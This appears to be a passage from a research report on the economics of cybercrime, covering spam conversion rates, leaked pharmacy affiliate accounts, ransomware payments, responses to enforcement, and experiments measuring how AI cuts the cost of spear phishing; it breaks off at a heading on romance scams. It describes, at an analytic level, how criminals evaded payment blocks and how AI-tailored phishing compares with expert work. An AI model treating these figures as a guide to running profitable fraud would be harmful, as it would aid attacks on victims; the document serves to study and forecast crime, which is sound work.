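The owners of the Storm botnet used a layer of intermediate machines to pass orders to the computers that sent spam. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues ran eight of these intermediaries and replaced the links in the emails with links to their own copy of the online pharmacy that Storm was advertising. Storm sent the spam it would have sent anyway, but people who clicked reached a harmless site that recorded their shopping baskets and returned an error when they tried to check out.

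| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing lists | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 sales came to one per 12.4 million emails. If all 28 buyers had paid, they would have spent $2,731.88, or just under $100 each. A spammer who kept the whole sum would break even at a sending cost of $7.86 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues put the market price at just under $80 per million, so hiring someone to send the campaign would have cost about ten times what those sales would have brought in. The real gap was probably wider, because pharmacies typically kept about half of each sale, which lowers the break-even cost to about $4. With so few sales, luck could have changed the count considerably,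 but even 40 sales would have raised the break-even cost only to about $11.

Storm kept sending the emails anyway. The researchers inferred that its owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves and so paid no market price, only the cost of building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guessed took two or three good programmers. The pharmacy emails went to almost exactly the same mix of email providers as the emails Storm used to infect new computers, which only the botnet's owners had a reason to send. Addresses that Storm had harvested from infected computers also appeared on the mailing lists for both kinds of email, but not on those for Storm's smaller campaigns. In the formula, the owners had replaced a cost per attempt, c, with a setup cost, F.

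The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, which implies that the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day. That is a good business, but far from the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM employee, quoted in the press, had claimed Storm was making. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their conversion rate to any other campaign, and rates differed widely even within their own data. Storm's fake greeting cards got about one recipient in 265,000 to run a program that would normally have infected the computer. This was 47 times the pharmacy campaign's success rate, with the same botnet in the same spring.

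### The pharmacies' accounts

Most spammers of the period worked as affiliates, earning a commission from a programme that built the websites, took the payments and had the pills shipped. A feud between owners of Russian programmes led to leaks of both sides' databases. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) analyses the leaked data, which cover more than $185 million in sales by GlavMed and SpamIt, which had the same owner, and by RX-Promotion. To check that the data were genuine, the researchers looked for test orders they had placed in earlier studies, and found all of them.

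Direct costs such as commissions, drugs, shipping and payment fees took between 63% and 77% of revenue, depending on the programme and year. RX-Promotion's balance sheets for seven months of 2010 also include overheads. Out of every $100 in sales, affiliates received $38, suppliers and shippers about $18, and payment processors $13, while the owners kept about $16. Profits of 10% to 20% also appear in chat logs from GlavMed and SpamIt, so RX-Promotion's margin seems to have been normal.

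A forecast about AI needs independent cost figures like these. Customer service and administration together cost RX-Promotion about $4 of every $100. A chatbot that did all of this work for free would have raised the owners' profit from $16 to about $20, which wouldn't have transformed the business. Any larger saving would have to come from the affiliates' $38. AI can write spam, but the databases don't show what the affiliates spent on writing, sending or anything else.

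Affiliates' earnings were extremely unequal. The top 10% brought in 75% to 90% of each programme's revenue. The median affiliate earned $292 a year at GlavMed and $428 at RX-Promotion, while the top five affiliates each made over $1 million within twelve months. Herley and Florêncio's fishing model, in which newcomers compete away the profits, fits the median affiliate well but the top earners badly. It also helps explain why SpamIt, which admitted affiliates only by invitation, had a higher median of $3,320.

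The model's other assumption, a limited stock of victims, does not hold for pharmacy spam. GlavMed and SpamIt each gained roughly 3,500 new customers a week for years, with no sign of slowing. Repeat orders made up 27% of revenue at GlavMed and 38% at SpamIt. Customers usually received their pills and some ordered again, but victims of a fake toll notice presumably don't come back. Pharmacy spam is therefore a better guide to the costs of a criminal business than to how quickly a fraud runs out of victims.

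The leak also bears on who was behind Storm's pharmacy emails. *Spamalytics* estimates that whoever sent them would have earned about $1.75 million a year in commission. According to the leaked records, SpamIt paid Storm's operator only $169,000 over almost three years for advertising its sites directly. This gives little support to the inference that the operator sent the emails, but it doesn't refute it, because the operator may have earned more from other programmes or from renting out the botnet.

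### The step that was hard to replace

If sending spam was cheap, some other step had to limit these businesses. To find it, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced the whole chain from email to delivery in *Click Trajectories*. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, identified the programmes behind the advertised shops, and placed over 100 orders for drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They could see which bank received the money for 76 purchases, and these involved only 13 banks. When each programme was weighted by its spam volume, three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods.

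Concentration alone doesn't make a step a bottleneck. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names, yet closing them would have achieved little because spammers could buy more the same day. What matters is the cost of a replacement, and here the steps differed enormously:

| What the spammer loses | Replacement |
|---|---|
| A domain name | Often under $1 when bought in bulk |
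| A thousand infected computers | $5 to $10 in Asia, about $200 in Western countries |
| A bank account that accepts card payments | Days or weeks of checks, setup fees, and a bank willing to take the risk |

Suppliers, by contrast, seemed plentiful.

The leaked accounts confirm that these businesses could easily lose their ability to take payments. GlavMed and SpamIt used 21 payment processors over the years, but three of them handled 84% of the revenue. Almost half never handled much, probably because they capped risky transactions. In May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, an Icelandic bank closed the accounts through which RX-Promotion sold controlled drugs such as opioids. RX-Promotion's processor needed twelve weeks to find new accounts, and the programme lost money in at least one month during that time.

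This episode also supports the prediction about payoffs and cash-out. Drugs with a potential for abuse made up 14% of RX-Promotion's orders in 2010 but nearly a third of its revenue, and in the months when it could take card payments for controlled drugs, those drugs brought in 48% of revenue. They earned more per order than other products, but RX-Promotion needed a bank willing to process the payments. RX-Promotion is only one programme, though, and GlavMed and SpamIt did well without selling the most tightly controlled opioids, such as oxycodone.

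The evidence that payment processing limited growth is weaker than the evidence that the business was vulnerable there. If processing had been the scarcest input, processors should have been able to charge the most. They took $13 of every $100, and often held back another $10 for up to six months. Affiliates took $38, and the best of them won higher commissions by threatening to move to a rival programme. Judging by these shares, attracting customers was the harder problem from day to day, and payment became the bottleneck when somebody closed an account. Card networks later closed many more accounts, which tested this more strongly. A forecaster in 2010 who predicted that payment processing would stop growth would have been right about where the business was vulnerable, but might have underestimated how much it could gain from better advertising.

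### What ransomware earns

Ransomware gangs have far fewer victims than spammers and take far more money from each. Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, so the gangs don't need a bank to accept them as customers. Most figures on ransomware come from companies that sell products or services to organisations worried about attacks, and each company sees a different set of victims.

The usual source for total ransom payments is Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. It traced $820 million in payments to ransomware gangs in 2025, about 8% less than in 2024, although the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50% (Chainalysis (2026), *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*). Later revisions may erase the decline. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million, and it expects the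 2025 figure to reach about $900 million (The Record, *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*). Even at $900 million, payments per claimed attack would have fallen by a third.

The US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, has nothing to sell, but its figures end in 2024. Banks and other firms reported 4,194 ransomware incidents to it from 2022 to 2024, with $2.1 billion in payments and a peak of $1.1 billion in 2023 (Orrick's *FinCEN reports ransomware payments exceeded $2.1B from 2022 to 2024* (2025)). The average was about $500,000 per incident.

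Takings per attack fell mainly because fewer victims pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the share who paid in Chainalysis's data dropped from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025. Other sources give quite different rates. Coveware, which helps companies respond to attacks and belongs to the backup-software firm Veeam, reports on its clients in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). In *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, Hinton (2026) summarises figures from GuidePoint, a security firm that negotiates with gangs. The security vendor Sophos (2026) surveyed organisations that had suffered an attack.

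| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims in its worldwide data | 28.8% | Median payment nearly $60,000 |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Clients from whom gangs only stole data | 15% | Median payment $150,000 (all clients) |
| GuidePoint, in Hinton, third quarter of 2026 | 29 clients in negotiations | Just under 21% | Average payment $321,000 |
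| Sophos, 2026 | Organisations whose data the gang encrypted | 48% | Median demand $698,000 |

The 15% and 48% figures differ largely because they count different victims. A company that can't read its files has a stronger reason to pay than one that only fears a leak. Sophos's rate has also stayed near 50% on average over four years, so the steep fall in the other data may partly reflect an increase in attacks that only steal data.

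GuidePoint's figures allow a rough estimate of what an attack is worth. In the third quarter of 2026, about six of its 29 clients paid an average of $321,000, which comes to $66,000 per negotiation, counting clients who paid nothing. A year earlier, half of its 18 clients paid an average of $240,000, or $120,000 per negotiation. The average payment rose, but gangs earned little more than half as much per negotiation. With so few cases, adding or removing one large payment would change the result.

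Ransomware gangs seem to be depleting victims' trust the way overfishing depletes a shared stock. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. According to Coveware, victims have since become more wary of paying for promises they can't check. A gang that breaks its word makes a little extra money but lowers what every other gang can charge. More gangs are also competing. The security vendor Check Point counted a record number of victims in the third quarter of 2026, with the ten largest groups accounting for less than half of the activity (Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). Better backups could also explain some of the refusals to pay.

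Ransomware gangs can cheaply buy access to networks from criminals called access brokers, who break in and sell the way in. The training institute SANS, citing Chainalysis, gives an average asking price of about $671 in 2025. If 28.8% of victims pay and a typical payment is $60,000, a victim is worth about $17,000 to the gang before its other costs. The gang could buy access to 25 networks for each one where it got as far as demanding a ransom, and still cover what it paid the brokers. Brokers' income has some value for forecasting, since Chainalysis finds that it tends to rise about 30 days before ransom payments do.

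Even an expensive break-in can cost little compared with what it earns. In early 2021 the CL0P gang used a previously unknown flaw in Accellion's file-transfer software to steal data from more than 100 organisations. The flaw reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the victims paid and that the gang probably made tens of millions. If an AI system had found the flaw for free, CL0P's profit would have risen by a few percent. The gang has since run four more campaigns of this kind, and its returns have fallen because victims learned that paying gained them little.

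This evidence fits the prediction that growth stops at the step that stays expensive, because attempts rose by half but takings didn't. The expensive step is getting the victim to pay, not cash-out, which had been the leading candidate. A model that makes break-ins cheaper would do little to make victims pay, but one that finds the most damaging document in a stolen archive, as Carlini and colleagues proposed, might help attackers a lot.

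### Easy entry or willingness to pay

Lists of victims by industry can't show whether gangs look for organisations that will pay or attack any they can break into. In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware's clients came most often from software services (17%), healthcare (14%) and professional services such as law firms (13%). Either explanation could account for healthcare's share, because hospitals can't tolerate downtime, which gives them reason to pay, and many lack the staff to fend off an attack. State and local governments paid in 72% of cases in Sophos's survey, more than any other sector, yet they aren't among Coveware's five most common industries. Government facilities are among the hardest-hit sectors in complaints to the FBI, which suggests that governments are missing from Coveware's top five because of who hires the company.

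Victims' size is a little more informative. Half of Coveware's clients had more than 750 employees, 19% had more than 10,000, and only about 5% had ten or fewer. Most businesses are tiny, so random attacks would produce a list with far more small firms. Small organisations are also easier to attack. In Sophos's survey, those with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% for those with 3,001 to 5,000. Gangs thus seem to pass over many easy targets that have little money, although Coveware's figures probably undercount ten-person firms, which are unlikely to hire a specialist. Access brokers also charge more for access to large enterprises, which suggests that gangs prefer targets with more money.

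Changes over time separate the two explanations better, and they indicate that the number of victims follows ease of entry. When the Akira gang found a useful vulnerability in mid-2025, its attacks reached record numbers within weeks, mostly against mid-sized companies (Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025)). Akira asked for less than other gangs and got paid more often. The insurer Beazley saw a similar pattern in the third quarter of 2026, when its cases rose by 38% and the share that began with an exposed online service rose from 14% to 28% (EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026)). If those shares hold for all its cases, attacks through exposed services account for about two thirds of the increase.

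Ransomware income depends on victims' willingness to pay. Among Coveware's clients, the median payment halved to $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the average nearly tripled to $1.88 million. A handful of very large payments pulled up the average, and a key source of them was a campaign by one gang, Silent Ransom, against prominent law firms. Its members phone employees while posing as IT support, and have also walked into offices to copy files. By autumn, several gangs were using the profile pages on law firms' websites to identify senior partners, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Coveware expects most of the 100 largest US firms to be affected before the campaign ends. It admits to using fear in that warning and would profit from the resulting business, but the payments are hard to explain by ease of entry.

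Akira resembles Herley's scalable attacker and Silent Ransom his targeted one, and the two coexist. Silent Ransom supports the prediction that the largest losses stay where payoffs are best, since a few costly attacks caused more losses than a great many cheap ones. But its costs are mostly research and phone calls. If AI does that work, the number of firms worth a personal call could grow quickly, and losses might spread across more firms.

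### Businesses that left no records

These records cover only businesses that lasted long enough for somebody to study them. The three pharmacy programmes had operated for five years or more, while programmes that collapsed after a month left no databases to leak. PharmaLeaks does include failed affiliates, so we know that the typical affiliate earned almost nothing, but it shows only their income, not their expenses. The ransomware figures also leave out expenses, so we can't calculate a profit margin from them as we can for RX-Promotion. They also depend on gangs' own claims about whom they attacked, which gangs have reasons to exaggerate.

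Crimes that nobody tried because they would have lost money are a bigger problem, since people might start committing them if costs fall. In principle, a break-even calculation can identify them. By the figures in *Spamalytics*, advertising pills through a rented botnet should have been unprofitable. Yet SpamIt's second-highest earner collected almost $3 million in commission on sites that McCoy and colleagues had seen advertised by several botnets. Either that affiliate paid much less than $80 per million emails, or the emails sold far more pills than Storm's did.

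## What happened when costs, payoffs or risks changed

Break-even calculations show what criminals ought to do if a cost falls or a payoff rises. Sometimes a cost, payoff or risk changes for reasons outside criminals' control, such as a jump in the world price of copper or a new rule at a card network, and researchers can compare the affected crimes with similar, unaffected ones. These natural experiments come closest to a causal test of the models. None of those below involves AI, and most are messy because several terms of the profit formula changed at once.

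### Thieves follow prices

The clearest measurement of how criminals respond to payoffs comes from ordinary theft. In *The Changing Returns to Crime*, Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin (2019) used London police records of items stolen in burglaries, robberies and other thefts between 2002 and 2012. They matched 44 kinds of goods, such as phones, bicycles and rings, to shop prices and checked whether thefts of each kind rose and fell with its price. Tracking each kind of good over time let them control for lasting differences between goods, such as how easy they are to carry. They also compared goods within the same month to control for changes that affect every kind of theft, such as extra police.

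When the price of a good rose by 10%, thefts of it rose by about 3.5%. About half of the response came in the same month, and most of it within three months. This speed makes many other explanations unlikely, because within a month owners don't all buy better locks and manufacturers don't redesign their products.

When a good becomes popular, its price rises but there may also be more of it to steal, so price alone may not explain a rise in thefts. Metal avoids this problem because world markets set its price, and demand in China could make copper more expensive without adding to the copper cable in London. Using only the changes in scrap prices that followed world prices, Draca and colleagues found that a 10% rise led to about 15% more metal thefts and 18% more copper thefts. Copper thefts grew by 26.7% a year over the decade, and rising prices account for most of that growth.

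Metal thieves may respond more strongly to price changes than phone thieves because they can melt copper down to make it untraceable and sell it to scrap dealers at the going rate, so they get the full benefit of a rise in the market price. Someone with a stolen phone has to find a buyer and accept a discount. Part of the gap could also come from measurement, since the researchers had scrap dealers' actual prices for metal but only shop prices for phones.

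A national survey of victims, which includes thefts that nobody reported to the police, gives a similar result. This matters because people may be more likely to report a theft when they have lost something valuable, which would make thefts of expensive goods appear to rise. In the survey, a 10% rise in a good's value went with 5.2% more thefts, or 4.2% more counting only those reported to the police. This is a rougher test, because it covers 21 kinds of goods and only compares 2002 with 2012.

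Higher prices might increase total theft or only change what thieves take. Comparing goods with each other can't distinguish the two, because a burglar who takes a phone instead of a DVD player adds one phone theft and removes one DVD player theft. Draca and colleagues therefore also added up thefts of all 44 kinds of goods and compared the total with the price of a typical haul. A 10% rise in that price went with about 4% more theft, even after they allowed for wages and unemployment. This suggests that thieves don't merely switch between goods, although one city's total over one decade is much weaker evidence than 44 separate series.

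Changing prices also account for only 10–15% of the long-term decline in property theft, which fell by 35% over the decade. Even a forecaster who had known every future price would have predicted a much smaller fall.

### Large payments and weak checks

Payoffs changed far more in US unemployment insurance during the pandemic. In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for the self-employed and others whom the regular programme didn't cover. Applicants certified their own work history, and states often had no employer to ask. The average benefit was $232 a week, according to *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. From April through July 2020 the federal government added $600 a week, according to KSL's *Pandemic jobless benefits fraud likely tops $60B, government report says*. A successful false claim was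 therefore worth about $830 a week in those months, and states could backdate the payments.

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud across all the unemployment programmes came to $100–135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11–15% of everything they paid out. The Labor Department, which oversees the programmes, thinks this is probably too high, but GAO stands by it. The states reported recovering only $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, about 1% of the estimate, so fraudsters who had been paid had a close to zero chance of losing the money.

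Claimants in the regular programme also received the $600 supplement, so it can't explain why GAO found higher fraud rates in the new programme. *Up to 135 billion in pandemic unemployment fraud and still counting*, a commentary from the think tank AEI, splits GAO's estimate into $51–86 billion for the new programme and $49 billion for all the others. The higher fraud rate suggests that weak checks were a cause. But the other programmes had better checks and still lost an estimated $49 billion, which suggests that the size of the payments mattered too. The comparison can't separate the two effects cleanly, because a freelancer's income is harder to verify than an employee's under any rules.

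States tightened their checks as the fraud became obvious. The share of states surveyed by GAO that verified applicants' government-issued ID rose from 35% in April 2020 to 85% by May 2021. Congress also began requiring proof of past work in December 2020. AEI reports that claims then fell sharply. Some of that drop must have come from people finding jobs or lacking the right papers, so it doesn't measure how much fraud the checks prevented.

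Some fraudsters didn't need to respond to the new checks. One state started verifying identities in August 2020, but only for new claims. It kept paying a suspicious July claim for 65 weeks, at a cost of more than $13,000. Two other states noticed criminals diverting genuine claimants' benefits, and had some success stopping this with extra identity checks.

This fraud also earned a lot for little labour. One offender used stolen identities to file about 250 claims in several states, and a court ordered the offender to repay $1.6 million, or roughly $6,400 per claim. Free software to fill in the forms would have added almost nothing to the profit. The case fits the prediction that the largest losses stay where payoffs are high and cash-out is easy, since the government sent the money directly to whoever applied.

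### Closing the spammers' bank accounts

The leaked pharmacy accounts did not settle whether payment processing limited spam businesses. A stronger test began in 2011, when Visa tightened its rules on risky merchants. Owners of drug and software brands began placing undercover orders with the shops that spam advertised to learn which bank took the money. They then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank.

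For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues were already placing orders with 40 programmes that sold drugs or counterfeit software, so they could observe the effect of complaints about the programmes' merchant accounts. Whenever a programme stopped using an account, the researchers recorded what happened to their next order. Programmes also abandon accounts for other reasons, so the accounts that drew no complaint serve as a comparison.

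| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through at a new bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints led programmes to switch banks, but overall they hardly raised the share that could no longer take payments. The results differed by product. After complaints, orders for counterfeit software failed in 6 of 16 cases, about twice the usual rate, while orders for drugs failed in 4 of 32, slightly less often than without a complaint.

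McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to the persistence of the complaints. One large software company complained about every programme that sold its products, and then about every new account those programmes opened. A bank that took on such a customer could expect trouble within weeks. Complaints about drugs were less consistent, and the drug business was larger and more profitable. By the end of 2011, a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for counterfeit software.

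The table also makes survival look cheaper than it was. A programme that lost its bank often forfeited money that the bank was holding back against refunds, in many cases more than $1 million. It then had to find ways around the rules:

- Pharmacies disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. They had labelled close to 90% of transactions correctly in 2010, but in the last two months of the study they mislabelled about 70%.
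- Some demanded photo ID to keep out undercover buyers, which also drove away real ones. One affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders still went through.
- Two software sellers dropped the products of the company that was complaining, and kept their banks.

Brand owners chose which accounts to complain about, so the two columns may differ in other ways. Some orders may also have failed because shops recognised the researchers as investigators. There were only 16 software accounts, so a couple of different outcomes would change the percentages a lot.

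Even so, the software campaign is good evidence for the prediction that growth stops at the step that stays expensive. Domains, spam and copies of the software remained cheap, but most sellers could not do business without a bank. Some tried PayPal and Bitcoin, without success. Ransomware gangs have since shown that cryptocurrency can work when victims are desperate, so the same campaign would achieve much less against those gangs. A bottleneck can last for years and then disappear when a new payment method arrives.

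Chip cards moved fraud in a similar way. Criminals can copy a card's magnetic stripe, but a chip generates a new code for each purchase, which makes counterfeits far harder to use in shops with chip readers. Stolen card numbers still worked online, so fraud shifted towards purchases where nobody presents a card. But people were also starting to shop online more, so displacement can explain only part of the growth in online fraud.

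### Treaties, arrests and takedowns

Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, show how attackers respond to the chance of arrest. The Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, commits countries to helping each other investigate such crimes. *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) compared attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008 and found that enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%.

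The convention's effect depended on cooperation between countries. Those that enforced it without reservations had up to 68.7% fewer attacks, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2017). Those that opted out of parts of it, such as preserving stored data for foreign investigators, had no decline. Attackers often operate from abroad, so a law adds little to their chance of arrest if it can only be enforced within one country.

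Attacks also rose in countries that didn't enforce the convention, which Hui and colleagues interpret as displacement. This makes the effect on the world total hard to judge. Suppose two groups of countries each suffer 100 attacks a day, and enforcement in one group drives ten of its attacks to the other. Comparing the groups would then show a gap of 20 attacks, 90 against 110, even though the total is still 200. Governments also choose when to join a treaty, and those that take cybercrime seriously may improve their networks' security in the same years.

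Since then, attackers have been able to rent what they need. Websites known as booters sell denial-of-service attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how the number of attacks changed after various police actions. According to a summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, and prison sentences had no widespread effect because attackers in one country ignored sentences in another. The FBI's seizure of booter websites at the end of 2018 suppressed the market for months.

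APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) gives a less favourable account of that operation. The FBI seized fifteen domains, but one of the services moved to a domain its owners had registered in advance. Within three days, that domain was among the million most popular on the web. APNIC argues that such seizures do little for victims, because the machines that generate the traffic keep running. Both accounts could be right, since one well-prepared service can recover quickly while the market as a whole stays depressed.

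A later, global round of takedowns had a shorter effect, reducing attacks worldwide for at most about six weeks, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* by Vu, Collier and colleagues. Operators may have learned to prepare for seizures, although differences between the takedowns could also explain the shorter effect.

Two other measures target booters' workers and customers. In a talk about their study, Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who manage booters' servers, a tedious and low-status job. If few people with the right skills want that job, the shortage limits booters, though AI may ease it by doing the work itself. They also list advertising among the measures that worked. British police aimed adverts at potential customers, warning them that buying attacks is illegal.

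Those adverts probably wouldn't work on a fraud gang. They raised the perceived chance of arrest among people for whom V in the profit formula was small, since many booter customers are teenagers and gamers who gain little from an attack and have plenty of other things to do. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post by Vu's team, suggests that it would be a success if the only people still using these services were committed criminals.

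### Attackers who keep their old tools

Criminals reused the same exploits for about 600 days before replacing them on a large scale. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2017) reports this as the main result of *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2017), which used two million attack signatures, the traces by which security software recognises known attacks, to test the assumption in most models that an attacker will switch as soon as something better comes along.

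Economists call this pattern inaction. If switching costs a lump sum, an attacker does better to accept declining results until they fall below some threshold. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, collected prices from a Russian criminal market, where a package of exploits cost about $2,400 on average. Suppose an attacker's old package still earns $40 a day and a new one would earn $50. The extra $10 a day would take 240 days to cover the price, so keeping the old package can be reasonable, especially since the new one might also be losing its effect by then.

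The delay may shrink if AI makes exploits cheaper. By the same arithmetic, the new package would pay for itself in 24 days if its price fell to $240. Allodi found that, even before today's AI models, selected exploits were reaching the market sooner after a flaw was disclosed, and that high prices held back the use of exploits in mass attacks. Cheaper exploits should therefore lead to faster switching and more attacks.

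Signature data probably exaggerate the delay somewhat, because security software recognises old attacks more reliably than new ones. Old exploits also remain useful only because many people don't update their software. The 600-day figure is for mass attacks, in which each victim is worth little. By contrast, when the Akira ransomware gang found a useful vulnerability in 2025, its attacks reached record numbers within weeks.

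### How much moves, and how fast

In nearly all of these cases, some blocked criminals found another way, as the displacement prediction implies. The merchant accounts provide the closest thing to a measure of how many. After a complaint, the next order still went through in 38 of 48 cases, 33 of them at a new bank. For software sellers, who faced the most thorough campaign, it went through in 10 of 16. But these figures count sellers that could still take a payment, not their sales. A pharmacy that lost nine tenths of its customers counts the same as one that lost none, so the share of business that moved was probably smaller.

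Displacement was most complete where the next-best option was nearly as good, such as another domain or another lenient bank, and weakest where defenders closed off the alternatives at the same time. This is consistent with the models, and it means no single displacement rate applies to all crimes.

Changes to payoffs and cash-out affected criminals more than arrests did, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the police, who can double arrests and still hardly change a criminal's expected profit. In the invented toll-text scam, suppose an arrest would cost the scammer $500,000. Doubling the chance of arrest from 0.1% to 0.2% would cost the scammer $500 on average, whereas a 10% fall in the payoff would cost $6,000. Criminals who carry on after a few arrests may therefore be weighing the risk correctly.

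The speed of the response varied even more than its size.

| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| A booter moves to a spare domain | Three days |
| Attacks recover after the global booter takedown | At most about six weeks |
| RX-Promotion's processor replaces its accounts for controlled drugs | Twelve weeks |
| Thieves respond to a change in prices | Mostly within three months |
| Mass attackers replace their exploits | About 600 days |

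Criminals switched methods fastest when they had lost their income and had a cheap replacement ready, and slowest when the old method still paid and the new one cost money upfront. A forecast based on costs and payoffs can therefore predict the right change but misjudge its timing by a year or more, especially for crimes that already work well without AI.

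## Experiments on what AI does to attackers' costs and success

Experiments can estimate terms in the profit formula before criminals change their behavior. Researchers have used volunteers, old email archives and simulated networks to measure how AI changes the cost per attempt, c, and the chance that an attempt works, p. AI made most attempts much cheaper. Its effect on success was less consistent. It only matched human experts at writing phishing emails, but did better than human chat partners in a small trial of romance scams. None of these experiments measured cash-out or the chance of arrest.

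### Phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested spear phishing (phishing tailored to the recipient) in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected to receive marketing emails and had stated their affiliation and field of work. For two of the four groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email with a link. Human experts wrote to another group, and a control group got ordinary spam. The researchers estimated what each method would earn an attacker, after subtracting a wage for the attacker's time.

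| Email | Recipients who clicked | Human time per email | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 minutes | −$4.00 |
| Written by experts | 54% | 30 minutes | −$2.00 |
| Written by AI | 54% | 1 minute | $94.80 |
| Written by AI, corrected by a human | 56% | 4.4 minutes | $36.50 |

The profit estimates assume that a successful fraud brings in $136, that an hour of work costs $5.47 (the average Russian wage), and that 2.35% of clicks lead to money, a typical rate for legitimate online marketing. On these figures, an email written by an expert or by AI brings in about $1.73. The expert's email takes half an hour and costs $2.74, so it loses money. The AI email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of a person's time. AI therefore cut the cost, c, about 20-fold and left the success rate, p, unchanged. However, with only about 25 people per group, the trial could easily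 have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in click rates.

The saving depends on experts spending half an hour on each recipient, but in the trial they wrote one email, about research jobs for students of any subject, and sent it to their whole group. If that half hour is spread over 25 recipients, the experts make about $81 an hour, nearly as much as the AI. Heiding and colleagues expect a single email to work badly on a larger and more varied crowd, which seems right. But that means AI saves a lot only where each recipient needs a different email.

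Setting up the AI tool also took the researchers about 260 hours, which they value at $16,120. An attacker would have to email about 10,000 people to recover that sum, or about 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks led to money. In Herley's terms, AI makes a targeted attack more like a scalable one, with a higher fixed cost (F) and a much lower cost per target (c).

The estimated takings are probably far too high. Even the ordinary spam got clicks from 12% of the volunteers, while only about one in 8,000 of the pharmacy emails that the Storm botnet delivered led to a visit. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails, and the researchers made sure the messages got past spam filters. The calculation also leaves out the work of turning a click into money. If banks reversed half of the payments and cash-out took 40% of the rest, as in the invented toll-text scam, an attacker using the AI method would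 still earn $22 an hour more than a Russian wage. An attacker who could earn the average US wage of $34.55 an hour would do better in a legal job.

### What personal details add

The trial doesn't show that personal details help, because the experts' general email did as well as the tailored ones. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) studied personal details more closely. Five language models wrote 17,916 phishing emails based on posts from 200 public Instagram profiles. A panel of AI models judged 75–92% of these emails to be personalised, depending on which model wrote them, compared with 8.6% of 3,937 real spear-phishing emails from an industry database.

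Seventy people then rated a sample of the emails for suspiciousness on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI phishing emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. People who saw the AI emails rated genuine office emails 3.11, so they found the AI phishing slightly less suspicious than genuine email.

This comparison favours the AI emails because the real ones came from a database of reported phishing, so somebody had already recognised them. The real emails were also worse written, so the gap reflects fluency as well as personal detail. Comparing the AI emails only with each other avoids both problems. Those that raters found more personal also seemed less suspicious, with a correlation of −0.49, but this covers only 35 emails. The raters weren't the targets, so they couldn't tell whether a detail was true, and nobody measured clicks.

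Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite better evidence from an earlier experiment, in which information from social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. If this result holds for today's emails, personal details multiply the success rate, p, by 4.5.

AI has nearly removed the labour of tailoring emails. Using the models to write one from someone's posts cost between 0.2 and 0.4 cents. Delivering an email now costs more than writing it, because spam filters soon block a web domain that sends too many messages and attackers have to replace it. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of replacing domains at about one cent per email. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also expect delivery to become the main obstacle, which fits the prediction that growth stops at a step AI doesn't make cheaper. However, delivery is a different step from cash-out, and one cent per email is a low barrier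 if the earnings are anywhere near those in the table.

### Romance scams

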